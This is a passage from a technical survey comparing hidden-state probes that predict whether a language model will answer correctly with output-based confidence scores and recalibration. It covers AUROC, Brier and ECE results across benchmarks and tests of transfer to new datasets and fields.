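- **LoRA:** the same network reads the hidden state, but training also adjusts the model through low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method leaves a large weight matrix as it is and adds the product of two thin ones. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the thin matrices here have 65,536 trainable numbers between them, compared with 16.8 million in the original.
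- **LoRA + Prompt:** the prompt asks whether the answer is correct and offers "i" for no and "ii" for yes. LoRA trains the model to put the right probabilities on these two options, which makes this a trained version of P(True).

The training data were about 20,000 graded answers to questions from 16 benchmarks, and 2,000 of those answers were used for recalibration. The test was MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, in its usual multiple-choice form and in an open-ended form without the options. MMLU wasn't one of the 16 benchmarks, so this is a somewhat harder test than holding out part of a single dataset.

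On multiple-choice questions, even the frozen probe did better than the untrained methods. On open-ended questions, it did clearly worse than LoRA + Prompt, and good results required both training the model and wording the task as a question. Among the untrained methods, sampling ten answers and measuring how much they agreed gave good calibration but poor ranking. Verbalised confidence, also untrained, ranked answers about as well as the weaker trained methods but was poorly calibrated even after recalibration.

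Training the model needs a safeguard, so Kapoor and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions. The average ECE was 10.8% with the penalty and 29.9% without it, while AUROC was nearly the same (71.6% with it and 70.2% without).

They also varied the amount of training data, starting from 200 examples. About 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat the simpler untrained methods on open-ended MMLU, and were almost as useful as 20,000. Larger sets kept improving calibration and ranking, but with diminishing returns after about 5,000. Another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, graded the open-ended answers, and its grades were imperfect. In a check on five subjects, its accuracy estimates differed from human graders' by 8.7 percentage points on average.

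These results don't show how much worse a question-only head would do if the model were left frozen. Judging an open-ended answer means relating it to the question, and the frozen probe may have done this poorly. When Kapoor and colleagues replaced the answers in the training data with incorrect ones but kept the original grades, LoRA + Prompt's performance fell sharply, to about the frozen probe's level. Much of its advantage therefore came from using the answer, which a question-only head doesn't receive.

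### Predicting whether a program will work

More recent work has tested question-only probes on programming, where running a program against a set of tests shows whether it is correct. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, from June 2026, the open model Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 passed 40% of 444 tasks from the benchmark LiveCodeBench on its first attempt. A logistic regression on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt predicted, with an AUROC of 0.881, which tasks the model would pass on that attempt.

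Each split left only about 355 tasks for training, far fewer than the 2,560 entries in the hidden state. With so few examples, an unrestricted probe could fit the training labels perfectly by chance. The author therefore compressed the hidden states to the directions in which they vary most, then penalized large weights.

Harder tasks tend to have longer descriptions, and prompt length alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.657. To test whether the probe was just measuring length, the author fitted a straight line that predicted each of the probe's 2,560 input values from prompt length, subtracted the prediction, and trained a new probe on what was left. Its AUROC was 0.842. Three models that used only length but were more flexible than a straight line did no better than 0.657, so most of the probe's success comes from something other than length.

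That source could still be fairly shallow. LiveCodeBench labels its tasks easy, medium or hard, and the study doesn't report how well those labels alone would have predicted success. The study also stopped the model after 1,024 tokens, so the model could fail a task because the program it needed was too long, and a probe could score well partly by predicting the length of the solution.

The probe's reported AUROC is 0.881 ± 0.008, but that range reflects only different ways of splitting the same 444 tasks. The error from having only 444 tasks is about ±0.035, by a standard approximation. Even with this wider range, the probe is far better than prompt length. But the evidence comes from one model with 4 billion parameters. The study also reports no calibration figures, so it supports using the scores to rank tasks, but not as probabilities.

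In *Token Knowledge*, Wang, Song and Ge train probes to predict whether a given token will appear in the model's answer. Like P(IK), the probes predict this before the model has generated anything. But they predict correctness only if someone already knows which token the right answer contains.

### What a test on familiar questions can show

If a head will be used on the same kind of questions it was trained on, a held-out sample of those questions is the right test. A company whose customers keep asking about the same products could rely on the result without knowing why the head works.

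The test can't show that the head distinguishes what the model knows from what it doesn't within one kind of question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, for example, uses 784 questions written by its author in three categories: well-known facts, obscure facts, and events after the models' training data ended. Qwen3-1.7B got 62% of the first category right, 33% of the second and 19% of the third. A rule that gives every question its category's success rate would be perfectly calibrated on this set, with an AUROC of 0.68. It would also pass a held-out test, because a random split puts all three categories in both parts. On a new set of only obscure questions, it would give every question the same score, and its AUROC would drop to 0.5.

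A trained probe can learn a rule like this because the hidden state contains information about the question's topic and wording. The study therefore compares its probes with classifiers that get only the words of the question and simple features such as length, subject area and category. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best such classifier on all 784 questions, a difference within the variation between test splits. On the obscure questions alone, the probe was 2.5 points less accurate.

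The hidden state added more for Llama 3.2 3B. On samples with equal numbers of right and wrong answers from TriviaQA and PopQA, another set of factual questions, its probe was 21 to 25 points more accurate than the best text-based classifier. These margins were 5.7 and 2.2 times those of Qwen3-1.7B, which were therefore roughly 4 and 10 points. Qwen3-1.7B graded both models' answers, which is a weakness, but grading errors seem unlikely to explain all of Llama's lead. How much the hidden state adds to the question's text therefore depends on both the model and the questions. An ordinary held-out test doesn't show this because it measures only the probe's total score, not how much of that score could be achieved from the text alone.

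## Trained heads compared with the model's own probabilities

A self-knowledge head is worth training only if it does better than the probabilities the model already produces. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that their question-only probes beat verbalised confidence, but only the probes were trained on marked answers.

A fair comparison uses the same questions and the same target for both methods. If the target is whether a single answer is right, a token probability has an advantage because it is computed for that answer, while a question-only head doesn't take the answer as input. Both methods also need equal access to labels, because a probe trained on marked answers learns, among other things, how often the model is right on that kind of question.

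### Turning token probabilities and repeated answers into scores

For an answer $y$ with tokens $t_1,\dots,t_n$, the simplest score is the summed log-probability:

$$\log P(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i\mid x,t_{<i})$$

*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) also uses the per-token average described earlier, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities divided by $n$, the number of tokens. A correct 100-token program with a probability of 0.99 on every token has a sum of −1.01. A wrong two-token answer with a probability of 0.7 on each token has a sum of −0.71, so the sum ranks the wrong answer higher. The means are −0.01 for the program and −0.36 for the wrong answer, so the mean ranks the correct program higher.

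The mean log-probability can also mislead, because it can be high even when the model is unsure of the one token that determines whether the answer is right. Suppose the model is sure of nine tokens in a ten-token sentence but gives the tenth, a date that determines whether the answer is right, a probability of 0.3. The mean is −0.12, equivalent to a probability of 0.89 per token.

Answer entropy measures how much a model's answers vary when someone asks the same question repeatedly. If ten samples contain one answer seven times, another twice and a third once, the entropy is

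$$-(0.7\ln 0.7+0.2\ln 0.2+0.1\ln 0.1)=0.80.$$

Ten identical answers give an entropy of 0, and ten different ones give 2.30. Semantic entropy first groups answers that mean the same thing, so "Washington" and "George Washington" count as one.

Kadavath and colleagues tested both kinds of score in an appendix to their 2022 paper, starting with the mean token loss (the mean log-probability with its sign reversed) of the model's temperature-zero answer. They used the mean rather than the sum of the token losses because harder programming tasks need longer answers, so the sum would partly have measured length. On TriviaQA, right answers tended to have a lower loss than wrong ones. On HumanEval, a set of Python programming tasks, the model did poorly on all the problems where its loss was high.

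The entropy measure averaged $-\log P(A\mid Q)$ over 200 sampled answers per question. The idea was that a model would keep repeating an answer it knew and otherwise invent a new one each time. On TriviaQA, average entropy was lower on the questions the model got right, as expected. On HumanEval, entropy became a worse predictor as the models grew. The larger models solved harder problems and often wrote several different correct programs for the same task. A model that divides its answers evenly among four correct programs has an entropy of 1.39, while one that gives one wrong trivia answer 90% of the time and another 10% has an entropy of only 0.33. Semantic entropy would help with the programs only if its grouping method could recognise that differently written code does the same job.

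Another of their scores was the mean token loss over a single prompt containing 30 sampled answers. This loss is low when the answers repeat one another. The score separated known from unknown questions clearly on TriviaQA but much less well on HumanEval, where it also got worse as models got larger.

Kadavath and colleagues didn't compare any of these scores directly with P(IK). Readers can't compare the HumanEval results themselves either, because the appendix counts a problem as solved if the model has more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, while the main text uses single attempts.

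### Probes and output scores on the same questions

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compares a question-only probe with three output scores on medical questions, using four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Averaged over several styles of wording, the probe's AUROC was 13 to 31 points higher than that of token entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Token entropy was nearly useless here, and for Llama-3-8B its AUROC of 0.46 was slightly worse than chance. The probe also beat agreement among sampled answers by 6 to 11 points.

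P(True) was a much stronger baseline, with average AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.77. The probe scored 0.05 higher for Gemma-2-2B and 0.04 higher for Gemma-3-4B, but it tied with P(True) for Llama-3-8B and was within 0.01 of it for Qwen2.5-7B. For those two larger models, P(True) also varied less with the style of wording. The probe predicted hardly any better than P(True) for them, but it did so earlier, before the model had written an answer.

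Other probes, like those that Kapoor and colleagues trained, also read a proposed answer. The linear probe in *Inside-Out* (2025) learned to tell right from wrong answers to the same factual question, and beat scores based on token probabilities and on P(True) by an average relative margin of 40%. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) used only fifty question-answer triples to find a direction in the hidden states that separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.693, well above the log-probability baseline. Fifty examples is a very small advantage in labels, and simple recalibration with those labels would have done little for the baseline, because rescaling a log-probability can't change how it ranks answers.

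Adding inputs can also strengthen a baseline. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that run the same layers several times, and tests predictions made partway through a response, before the model states an answer. Adding hidden states to the log-probabilities raised the AUROC by 0.153, but by only about 0.05 when the baseline also included features of the question. The log-probabilities and question features together reached 0.681, and the hidden states alone reached 0.683. Most of what looked like private information in the hidden states was therefore available from simpler sources.

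### Recalibration as a rival to heads

The cheapest way to give an output score the benefit of labels is recalibration. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) describes two common methods. Platt scaling converts the score $s$ to a logit and fits a sigmoid with two parameters:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\,\text{logit}(s)+b)}}$$

Isotonic regression fits the best step function that never goes down. Suppose three equally large groups of questions have scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and the model gets 30%, 50% and 40% of them right. Accuracy falls between the last two groups, so the method merges them, and the new scores are 0.30, 0.45 and 0.45.

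Platt scaling and isotonic regression add no information about a question. Platt scaling keeps the ranking exactly as long as $a$ is positive, and isotonic regression changes it only by creating ties. But both can greatly reduce calibration error. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), they reduced the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B's answer probabilities and P(True) on mathematics questions by 39% to 93%.

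Probes can lose their lead in calibration when they and output-based scores are recalibrated the same way. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), two hidden-state probes gave strong confidence scores before any adjustment. After Platt scaling, four scores based on the model's outputs had ECEs between 0.016 and 0.037, generally lower than the probes'. The linear probe still had the best Brier score, but its lead over the best output-based score was small. This would happen if the linear probe ranked cases slightly better and all the scores were about equally well calibrated.

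### A benchmark with three models and seven datasets

In February 2026, Yang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, using Olmo-3-7B, Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off, and gpt-oss-20b. They tested seven datasets: TriviaQA, MATH-500, AIME and MMLU, which appeared in earlier sections, plus SimpleQA (obscure facts), GSM8K (school mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science). They sampled 100 answers to each test question to estimate expected accuracy, then computed each method's Brier score against that estimate.

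All the methods in the table below use only the question. This makes the comparison with a head fair, but it excludes the token probability of a finished answer. Isotonic regression used the same training questions as the probes. Yang and colleagues tuned the probes more, trying 13 learning rates and various other settings on validation data. Replacing the linear probe with a two-layer network didn't improve results.

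Lower scores are better, and bold marks the best of the five methods. The last row for each model gives the estimated score of a constant guess, calculated from Yang and colleagues' figures.

| Model and method | TriviaQA | SimpleQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Olmo-3-7B** | | | | | | | |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.272 | 0.274 | 0.044 | 0.063 | 0.213 | 0.156 | 0.267 |
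| Verbalised, recalibrated | 0.184 | 0.014 | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.154 | 0.120 | 0.121 |
| Question-only P(True) | 0.170 | 0.042 | 0.127 | 0.139 | 0.179 | 0.245 | 0.152 |
| Question-only P(True), recalibrated | 0.167 | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.052 | 0.176 | 0.123 | 0.122 |
| Probe | **0.110** | **0.013** | **0.036** | **0.037** | **0.109** | **0.100** | **0.107** |
| Constant guess (estimate) | 0.191 | at most 0.019 | 0.041 | 0.050 | 0.162 | 0.133 | 0.125 |
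| **Qwen3-8B** | | | | | | | |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.246 | 0.467 | 0.046 | 0.098 | 0.409 | 0.126 | 0.272 |
| Verbalised, recalibrated | 0.166 | **0.027** | 0.041 | 0.082 | 0.133 | 0.109 | 0.135 |
| Question-only P(True) | 0.325 | 0.601 | 0.048 | 0.112 | 0.473 | 0.155 | 0.342 |
| Question-only P(True), recalibrated | 0.148 | 0.028 | 0.039 | 0.074 | 0.090 | 0.103 | **0.124** |
| Probe | **0.116** | 0.031 | **0.038** | **0.047** | **0.058** | **0.099** | 0.157 |
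| Constant guess (estimate) | 0.192 | at most 0.030 | 0.041 | 0.086 | 0.112 | 0.117 | 0.128 |
| **gpt-oss-20b** | | | | | | | |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.120 | 0.189 | 0.025 | **0.019** | 0.058 | 0.080 | 0.107 |
| Verbalised, recalibrated | **0.081** | **0.022** | **0.025** | 0.022 | **0.055** | **0.075** | **0.090** |
| Question-only P(True) | 0.244 | 0.600 | 0.030 | 0.022 | 0.145 | 0.122 | 0.193 |
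| Question-only P(True), recalibrated | 0.142 | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.020 | 0.085 | 0.090 | 0.118 |
| Probe | 0.103 | 0.026 | 0.029 | 0.022 | 0.097 | 0.088 | 0.146 |
| Constant guess (estimate) | 0.158 | at most 0.037 | 0.027 | 0.015 | 0.117 | 0.100 | 0.127 |

The probe had the best score in all seven tests for Olmo-3-7B, five of seven for Qwen3-8B and none for gpt-oss-20b. It beat the raw question-only P(True) in all 21 tests but lost to the recalibrated version in seven.

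Reasoning probably explains part of the results for gpt-oss-20b. The prompt for verbalised confidence tells the model to reason about its uncertainty before giving a number, and gpt-oss-20b generates a long response even when the prompt asks only for "Yes" or "No". Its stated confidence can draw on this extra computation, while the probe reads the hidden state at the end of the question. Qwen3-8B got the same instruction to reason, but its raw confidence scores were worse than random guessing on SimpleQA, AIME and GPQA, so the instruction alone doesn't produce good estimates.

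Yang and colleagues also tested agreement among repeated answers, scored as the share of samples that match the most common answer. With 20 samples and no labels, this method beat the probe in 12 of the 21 tests, including GSM8K for all three models. It did badly on SimpleQA, with Brier scores from 0.052 to 0.152, because a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer gets a high agreement score, and more samples can't fix that. On TriviaQA, the Brier score for gpt-oss-20b got worse, from 0.127 with 5 samples to 0.141 with 20. Yang and colleagues didn't recalibrate the agreement scores, so it isn't clear how often the probe would still have done better if they had.

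### The benchmark's weak baseline

As the minimum that a useful method should beat, Yang and colleagues picked a random number between 0 and 1 for each question. This is a very low bar. Let $\bar\mu$ be the model's average accuracy on the test and $\sigma^2$ the variance of its expected accuracy across questions. They derive the random method's Brier score as

$$R=\tfrac13-\bar\mu+\bar\mu^2+\sigma^2.$$

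Predicting $\bar\mu$ for every question gives a score of exactly $\sigma^2$. The remaining terms in the formula equal $\tfrac1{12}+(\bar\mu-\tfrac12)^2$, so random guessing always scores at least 0.083 worse.

For Qwen3-8B on GPQA, $R$ is 0.2113 and the average accuracy is 49.65%. Rearranging the formula gives

$$\sigma^2 = 0.2113-0.3333+0.4965-0.2465=0.128.$$

The probe's Brier score is 0.157, which is clearly better than the random baseline but worse than predicting the model's average accuracy on the test questions for every question. Nobody would know that average exactly in advance, but an estimate that was off by 0.1 would add only 0.01 to the Brier score, which would still be better than the probe's.

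The calculation is approximate because the published random scores seem to come from simulation. For Olmo-3-7B on SimpleQA, the published score is 0.3133, but the lowest value the formula allows at that average accuracy is 0.3145. If Yang and colleagues drew one random number per question, the standard error on GPQA's 198 questions would be at most about 0.02. The probe's deficit for Qwen3-8B is larger than that. The rank correlation of −0.008 between the probe's scores and the model's expected accuracy also supports the deficit, because scores unrelated to accuracy can only add error to a constant guess. For gpt-oss-20b, the probe's deficit on GPQA (0.146 against 0.127) is small enough that it could be simulation error.

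SimpleQA allows a firmer check. The variance of numbers between 0 and 1 with average $\bar\mu$ can't exceed $\bar\mu(1-\bar\mu)$. Qwen3-8B gets 3.1% of the questions right, so always guessing 3.1% scores at most 0.0300, slightly better than the probe's 0.0306. The probe apparently couldn't predict the model's rare correct answers about obscure facts.

Lack of data may explain the failure on GPQA, where the probes had only 348 training questions, compared with 7,473 for TriviaQA. A probe with 4,096 weights can fit so few examples largely by chance, while a recalibration curve is much less likely to do so. Lack of data does not fully explain the failure, though, because the probe for Olmo-3-7B was trained on the same 348 questions and beat every method it was compared with.

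On TriviaQA and AIME, the constant guess loses to the probes for all three models. The probes really do distinguish between questions there.

### A single threshold that hides a right verdict

A model's output can look uninformative simply because its scale is wrong. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, judge YES or NO whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half contained one change that made them invalid. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. Yet a linear probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even on logical structures absent from the probe's training data.

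The researchers then looked at the output margin, the difference between the model's raw scores for YES and NO just before it picks a word. The margin requires no training and had an AUROC of 0.887. The model picks YES whenever the margin is above zero, but here the margins averaged 4.6 standard deviations above zero and none were below it. Most of the information had reached the output, but a cutoff of zero was too low to make use of it.

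Moving the cutoff to about 2.9, a value fitted on other logical structures, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The probe's accuracy was 89.8%, so this change closed 78% of the gap. Putting the cutoff at the median margin, which requires no labels beyond knowing that half the conclusions are valid, also gave 81%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had a similar effect, moving the average margin to the cutoff and raising accuracy to 81.4%.

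The probe improved less on the margin in larger models. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the margin had an AUROC of 0.979 and the probe 0.989. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.980 and 0.989. Recalibrating the cutoff cannot fix a margin that ranks examples in the wrong order. When Villuri and colleagues replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 with the options in one order, which means the ranking was almost perfectly backwards.

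These probes predict whether a conclusion is valid, not whether the model will be right. The two coincide for the smallest model because it always answers YES, which is right exactly when the conclusion is valid. They can differ when a model gives both answers. If the model correctly rejects an invalid conclusion, an ideal validity probe outputs 0 and an ideal self-knowledge head outputs 1. The study therefore shows how a threshold can hide a model's judgment of a statement, but provides less evidence about how well heads predict whether a model will be right.

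In another experiment, Villuri and colleagues had the models write the conclusions themselves and predicted the models' own success. For the 4-billion-parameter model, ten surface features of the written answer, such as its length and format, beat the hidden-state probes by 12 to 13 AUROC points. For predictions made before the model had written anything, four simple measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, beat every probe in transfer tests. All these results come from synthetic English tasks and models with at most 8 billion parameters, and natural questions might give hidden states more of an advantage.

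### How much comes from labels and how much from hidden states

Yang and colleagues' results give a rough estimate of how much of the probe's advantage comes from labels alone. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B's raw question-only P(True) scores 0.325 (lower is better). Predicting the model's average accuracy for every question would score about 0.192. Recalibrating P(True) brings the score to 0.148, because P(True) ranks the questions to some extent. The probe scores 0.116. Recalibration, which uses labels but no hidden states, therefore provides 85% of the probe's total improvement over raw P(True).

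For Olmo-3-7B on the same dataset, recalibration provides only 5% of the improvement, because its P(True) was fairly well calibrated from the start. The averages over all seven datasets are:

| Model | Question-only P(True) | After recalibration | Probe | Share of the probe's gain matched by recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.150 | 0.099 | 0.073 | 67% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.294 | 0.087 | 0.078 | 96% |
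| gpt-oss-20b | 0.194 | 0.072 | 0.073 | All of it |

SimpleQA raises the shares for Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Both models gave high P(True) scores to questions they nearly always got wrong, which anyone could have noticed by grading a few dozen answers.

The probe's advantage over recalibrated P(True) is mainly that it ranks questions better. On TriviaQA, the two had nearly the same ECE for Qwen3-8B, 0.030 for the probe and 0.034 for recalibrated P(True). But the probe's scores had a rank correlation of 0.64 with expected accuracy, compared with 0.49 for recalibrated P(True). For Olmo-3-7B, the correlations were 0.64 and 0.40. On MATH-500, they were 0.71 and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B, and 0.65 and 0.19 for Olmo-3-7B. The hidden states of these two models thus contain information about whether the model will answer correctly that is missing from its answers to "Are you able to answer the question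 correctly?"

That remainder depends on labels as well as hidden states, because the probe needs labels to find the right direction among thousands of entries. A classifier trained on a richer set of output scores might use the labels just as well. The logit lens provides such scores by applying a model's output layer to hidden states from earlier layers, which turns them into token probabilities. *LLM Microscope* (2025) offers some support for this possibility, reporting that trained classifiers did slightly better with logit lens features than with the raw hidden states. The useful information is apparently still present after conversion to probabilities, although computing them for earlier layers requires access to the inside of the model.

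For gpt-oss-20b, the probe on hidden states added little to the model's verbalised confidence, which ranked questions better on six of the seven datasets (on GPQA, its rank correlation was 0.58, against 0.21 for the probe). The exception was MATH-500, where the probe scored 0.54 and verbalised confidence 0.36. A trained head's performance therefore shouldn't be taken as evidence of hidden knowledge unless it exceeds that of recalibrated versions of whatever the model can already report.

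### What each method costs to run

Once trained, a probe needs the least computation of these methods, because the model has to process the question anyway and the probe adds only one weighted sum. Question-only P(True) needs one generated token, or a full response from gpt-oss-20b. Verbalised confidence often takes hundreds of tokens, since the model reasons before it gives a figure. The token probability of an answer takes almost no extra computation if the model was going to write the answer anyway. Measuring agreement among 20 answers requires generating all 20, and the entropy estimate from 2022 used 200.

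Most of the work of preparation is producing the labels. Yang and colleagues' labels for TriviaQA required 100 answers to each of 7,473 training questions, or about 750,000 answers per model, though a tenth of that would have been nearly enough for the probes. They list preparation as extra work for the probe alone, but the recalibrated methods used the same labelled questions. A developer who already has the labels and can read hidden states therefore needs very little extra work to add a probe, and can test it against the recalibrated scores on the same data.

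## Tests on new question types

Nearly every test so far has taken its questions from the dataset that trained the head. Users of a working system ask whatever they like, so a head will sooner or later score questions unlike any in its training data. The new questions can differ to three degrees:

- They can come from a new dataset in the same field, as when a head trained on general trivia scores questions about birth years.
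- They can come from a new field, such as mathematics.
- They can set a new kind of task, such as finishing a story or writing a program.

Each test needs to measure ranking and calibration separately. In the earlier example, shifting the logits ruined a head's probabilities without changing its ranking, but both can get worse when a head relies on cues specific to its training data.

### A new dataset in the same field

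In September 2025 Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested transfer with the difference-of-means method described earlier. If $\mu_{\text{true}}$ and $\mu_{\text{false}}$ are the average hidden states before right and wrong answers, a new question with hidden state $h$ gets the score

$$\text{score}(h)=\frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert},\qquad w=\mu_{\text{true}}-\mu_{\text{false}},\qquad \mu=\tfrac12(\mu_{\text{true}}+\mu_{\text{false}}).$$

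This is the distance from the midpoint $\mu$, measured along the line between the two averages. With made-up averages of (4, 3) and (1, −1), $w$ is (3, 4), its length is 5 and the midpoint is (2.5, 1). A hidden state of (3.5, 3) then scores (1 × 3 + 2 × 4)/5 = 2.2, which puts it on the side of the right answers.

The researchers learned the direction from TriviaQA for six open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B, Mistral 7B and Ministral 8B. They used a separate set of 10,000 TriviaQA questions to choose which layer to read. The models answered at temperature zero, with three worked examples in the prompt.

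One baseline was verbalised confidence. The other was a classifier that never sees the inside of the model. An embedding model from OpenAI turns the text of each question into 3,072 numbers, and a logistic regression learns from TriviaQA which questions the tested model gets right. The AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B were:

| Dataset | What the model has to give | Trained direction | Verbalised confidence | Text classifier |
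|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (familiar) | Answers to general trivia | 0.826 | 0.580 | 0.759 |
| Notable People | A person's birth year | 0.708 | 0.594 | 0.583 |
| Cities | The country a city is in | 0.880 | 0.694 | 0.672 |
| Medals | The country that won an Olympic event | 0.770 | 0.665 | 0.568 |
| Math operations | The result of a calculation | 0.835 | 0.913 | 0.449 |
| GSM8K | The answer to a school word problem | 0.499 | 0.598 | 0.573 |

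On the three new factual datasets, the direction still mostly ranked questions the model answered correctly above those it got wrong. Across the six models, its AUROC was 0.73 to 0.88 on Cities, 0.68 to 0.83 on Notable People and 0.59 to 0.77 on Medals. It beat the better of the two baselines by 7 to 22 points on Cities and by 6 to 12 on Notable People. On Medals, it ranged from 3.6 points below that baseline (Qwen 2.5 7B) to 10.5 above it (Llama 3.3 70B).

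Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also tried a stronger text classifier, made of boosted decision trees. On the familiar TriviaQA questions, it beat the direction for all six models, by 3 to 11 points, but it fell well behind on the new factual datasets. That suggests the hidden states hold information that generalizes better than the wording of the question. However, the text classifiers also differ from the direction in how they fit their input, and a crude method with little room to fit quirks may generalize better whatever its input.

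All these figures measure only ranking, and the study reports no ECE or Brier score. An appendix gives some indication of calibration by reporting how often a cutoff chosen on TriviaQA classifies questions correctly on the other datasets. For Ministral 8B on Cities, the AUROC was 0.840 but the cutoff's accuracy was 50.0%. (The accuracy seems to weight right and wrong answers equally, in which case 50% is no better than guessing.) The probe still ranked the questions well, but its scores had shifted relative to the cutoff. Learning both direction and cutoff from Cities raised the accuracy to 77.4%. Llama 3.3 70B showed no such shift on Cities, where accuracy was 79.7% with the TriviaQA cutoff and 80.8% with the Cities cutoff.

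Very high and very low scores seem to reflect the model's confidence. Some models replied "I don't know" to some questions. The study counted these replies as wrong, and these questions had lower scores than those the models tried to answer and got wrong. Many of the highest-scoring wrong answers were near misses, such as a birth year off by one.

Breadth of training data mattered more than quantity. A direction trained on only 160 TriviaQA questions worked fairly well, and one trained on 2,560 did as well as one trained on the full 48,540. But directions trained on one of the narrow datasets often failed on the others. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that point the same way and 0 for directions at right angles. Most pairs from narrow datasets were close to 0. Cities and Notable People were an exception, and their directions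 were also closer to the TriviaQA direction. A direction from a narrow dataset probably captures whatever correlates with correct answers in that dataset, such as the fame of a sport. Directions with a cosine near 0 may still overlap somewhat, because even 0.1 is well above the magnitude of about 0.016 that is typical for two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

Yang and colleagues also tested their probes on unfamiliar datasets, and report Brier scores against expected accuracy. A fair baseline is to keep predicting the model's average accuracy on the old dataset, which requires no new labels. Olmo-3-7B gets 49% of TriviaQA right but only 2% of SimpleQA, so this baseline would have a Brier score of about 0.23 on SimpleQA. The probe trained on TriviaQA scored 0.040 there, so its predictions must have dropped a long way on these obscure questions, as they should. They didn't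 drop far enough, since always predicting 2% would score at most 0.019. The other two models' probes behaved similarly. Transfer in the opposite direction went badly. Probes trained on SimpleQA, where the models nearly always fail, scored between 0.33 and 0.57 on TriviaQA.

Some of the good results in mathematics arise because a model's average accuracy is similar on the two datasets. The three models do well on both GSM8K and MATH-500, so always predicting each model's GSM8K average would score roughly 0.051, 0.097 and 0.015 on MATH-500. The GSM8K probes scored 0.050, 0.068 and 0.040, and only the Qwen3-8B probe was clearly better than predicting the average. Transfer from MATH to AIME is a harder test, because Olmo-3-7B's accuracy falls from 90% to 47% and Qwen3-8B's from 83% to 21%. Their MATH probes scored 0.120 and 0.077 on AIME, better than always predicting each model's true AIME average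 (about 0.162 and 0.112). The gpt-oss-20b probe failed on the same transfer, scoring 0.253 against a baseline of 0.117.

The results for programming are less encouraging. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, had stronger models repair faulty programs with as few changes as possible, and trained probes to predict which lines the repair would leave unchanged. The probes are applied to a finished program, so they estimate something closer to P(True) than to P(IK). In one version, Qwen2.5 Coder 7B both wrote the programs and supplied the hidden states. The AUROC for lines was 0.83 when the training data included all four datasets. When they left out the dataset they were testing on, it was 0.78, 0.72, 0.72 and 0.57. The lowest figure was for RepoCod, which takes its tasks from popular GitHub projects, while the other three datasets consist of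 self-contained exercises. Part of the drop may occur because pooling the datasets inflates the 0.83. The model passes about 70% of one dataset's tasks and 16% of RepoCod's, so a probe can get a good AUROC on the pooled test merely by recognising the dataset.

### A new field

Kadavath and colleagues trained one head for their 52-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA alone and another on TriviaQA, arithmetic, Python programming and LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage from a story. They rounded the labels for these scores, as described earlier.

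| Test | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, trivia only | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Mixed arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

GSM8K is the only remaining test of transfer for the head trained on four tasks, because the head's other scores come from question types it was trained on.

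On arithmetic, the head trained on trivia still ranked questions well but was poorly calibrated. Its AUROC of 0.928 was higher than on trivia, perhaps because sums vary so much in difficulty, but its Brier score of 0.194 was worse. If the head's logits for correct and incorrect answers followed two bell curves of equal width, a calibrated head with the same AUROC would have a Brier score of at most 0.11. Kadavath and colleagues found that heads trained only on trivia were mostly underconfident on new tasks, and here the model could do more sums than the head predicted.

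GSM8K questions were much harder to rank, and the trivia head's AUROC was only 0.624. The broader head reached 0.752, but it had been trained on arithmetic, so GSM8K was less of a new question type for it. The broader head was also better calibrated overall, but it was overconfident on GSM8K, where the trivia head had been mostly underconfident. Raising the scores to correct for the trivia head's underconfidence would therefore have made the broader head's scores worse.

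Kadavath and colleagues warn that the Brier scores for GSM8K should be interpreted carefully, because they come mostly from problems that the model gets wrong and to which the head gives low scores. If the model were right a quarter of the time, for instance, always predicting 0.25 would give a Brier score of 0.1875, slightly better than the trivia head's 0.200.

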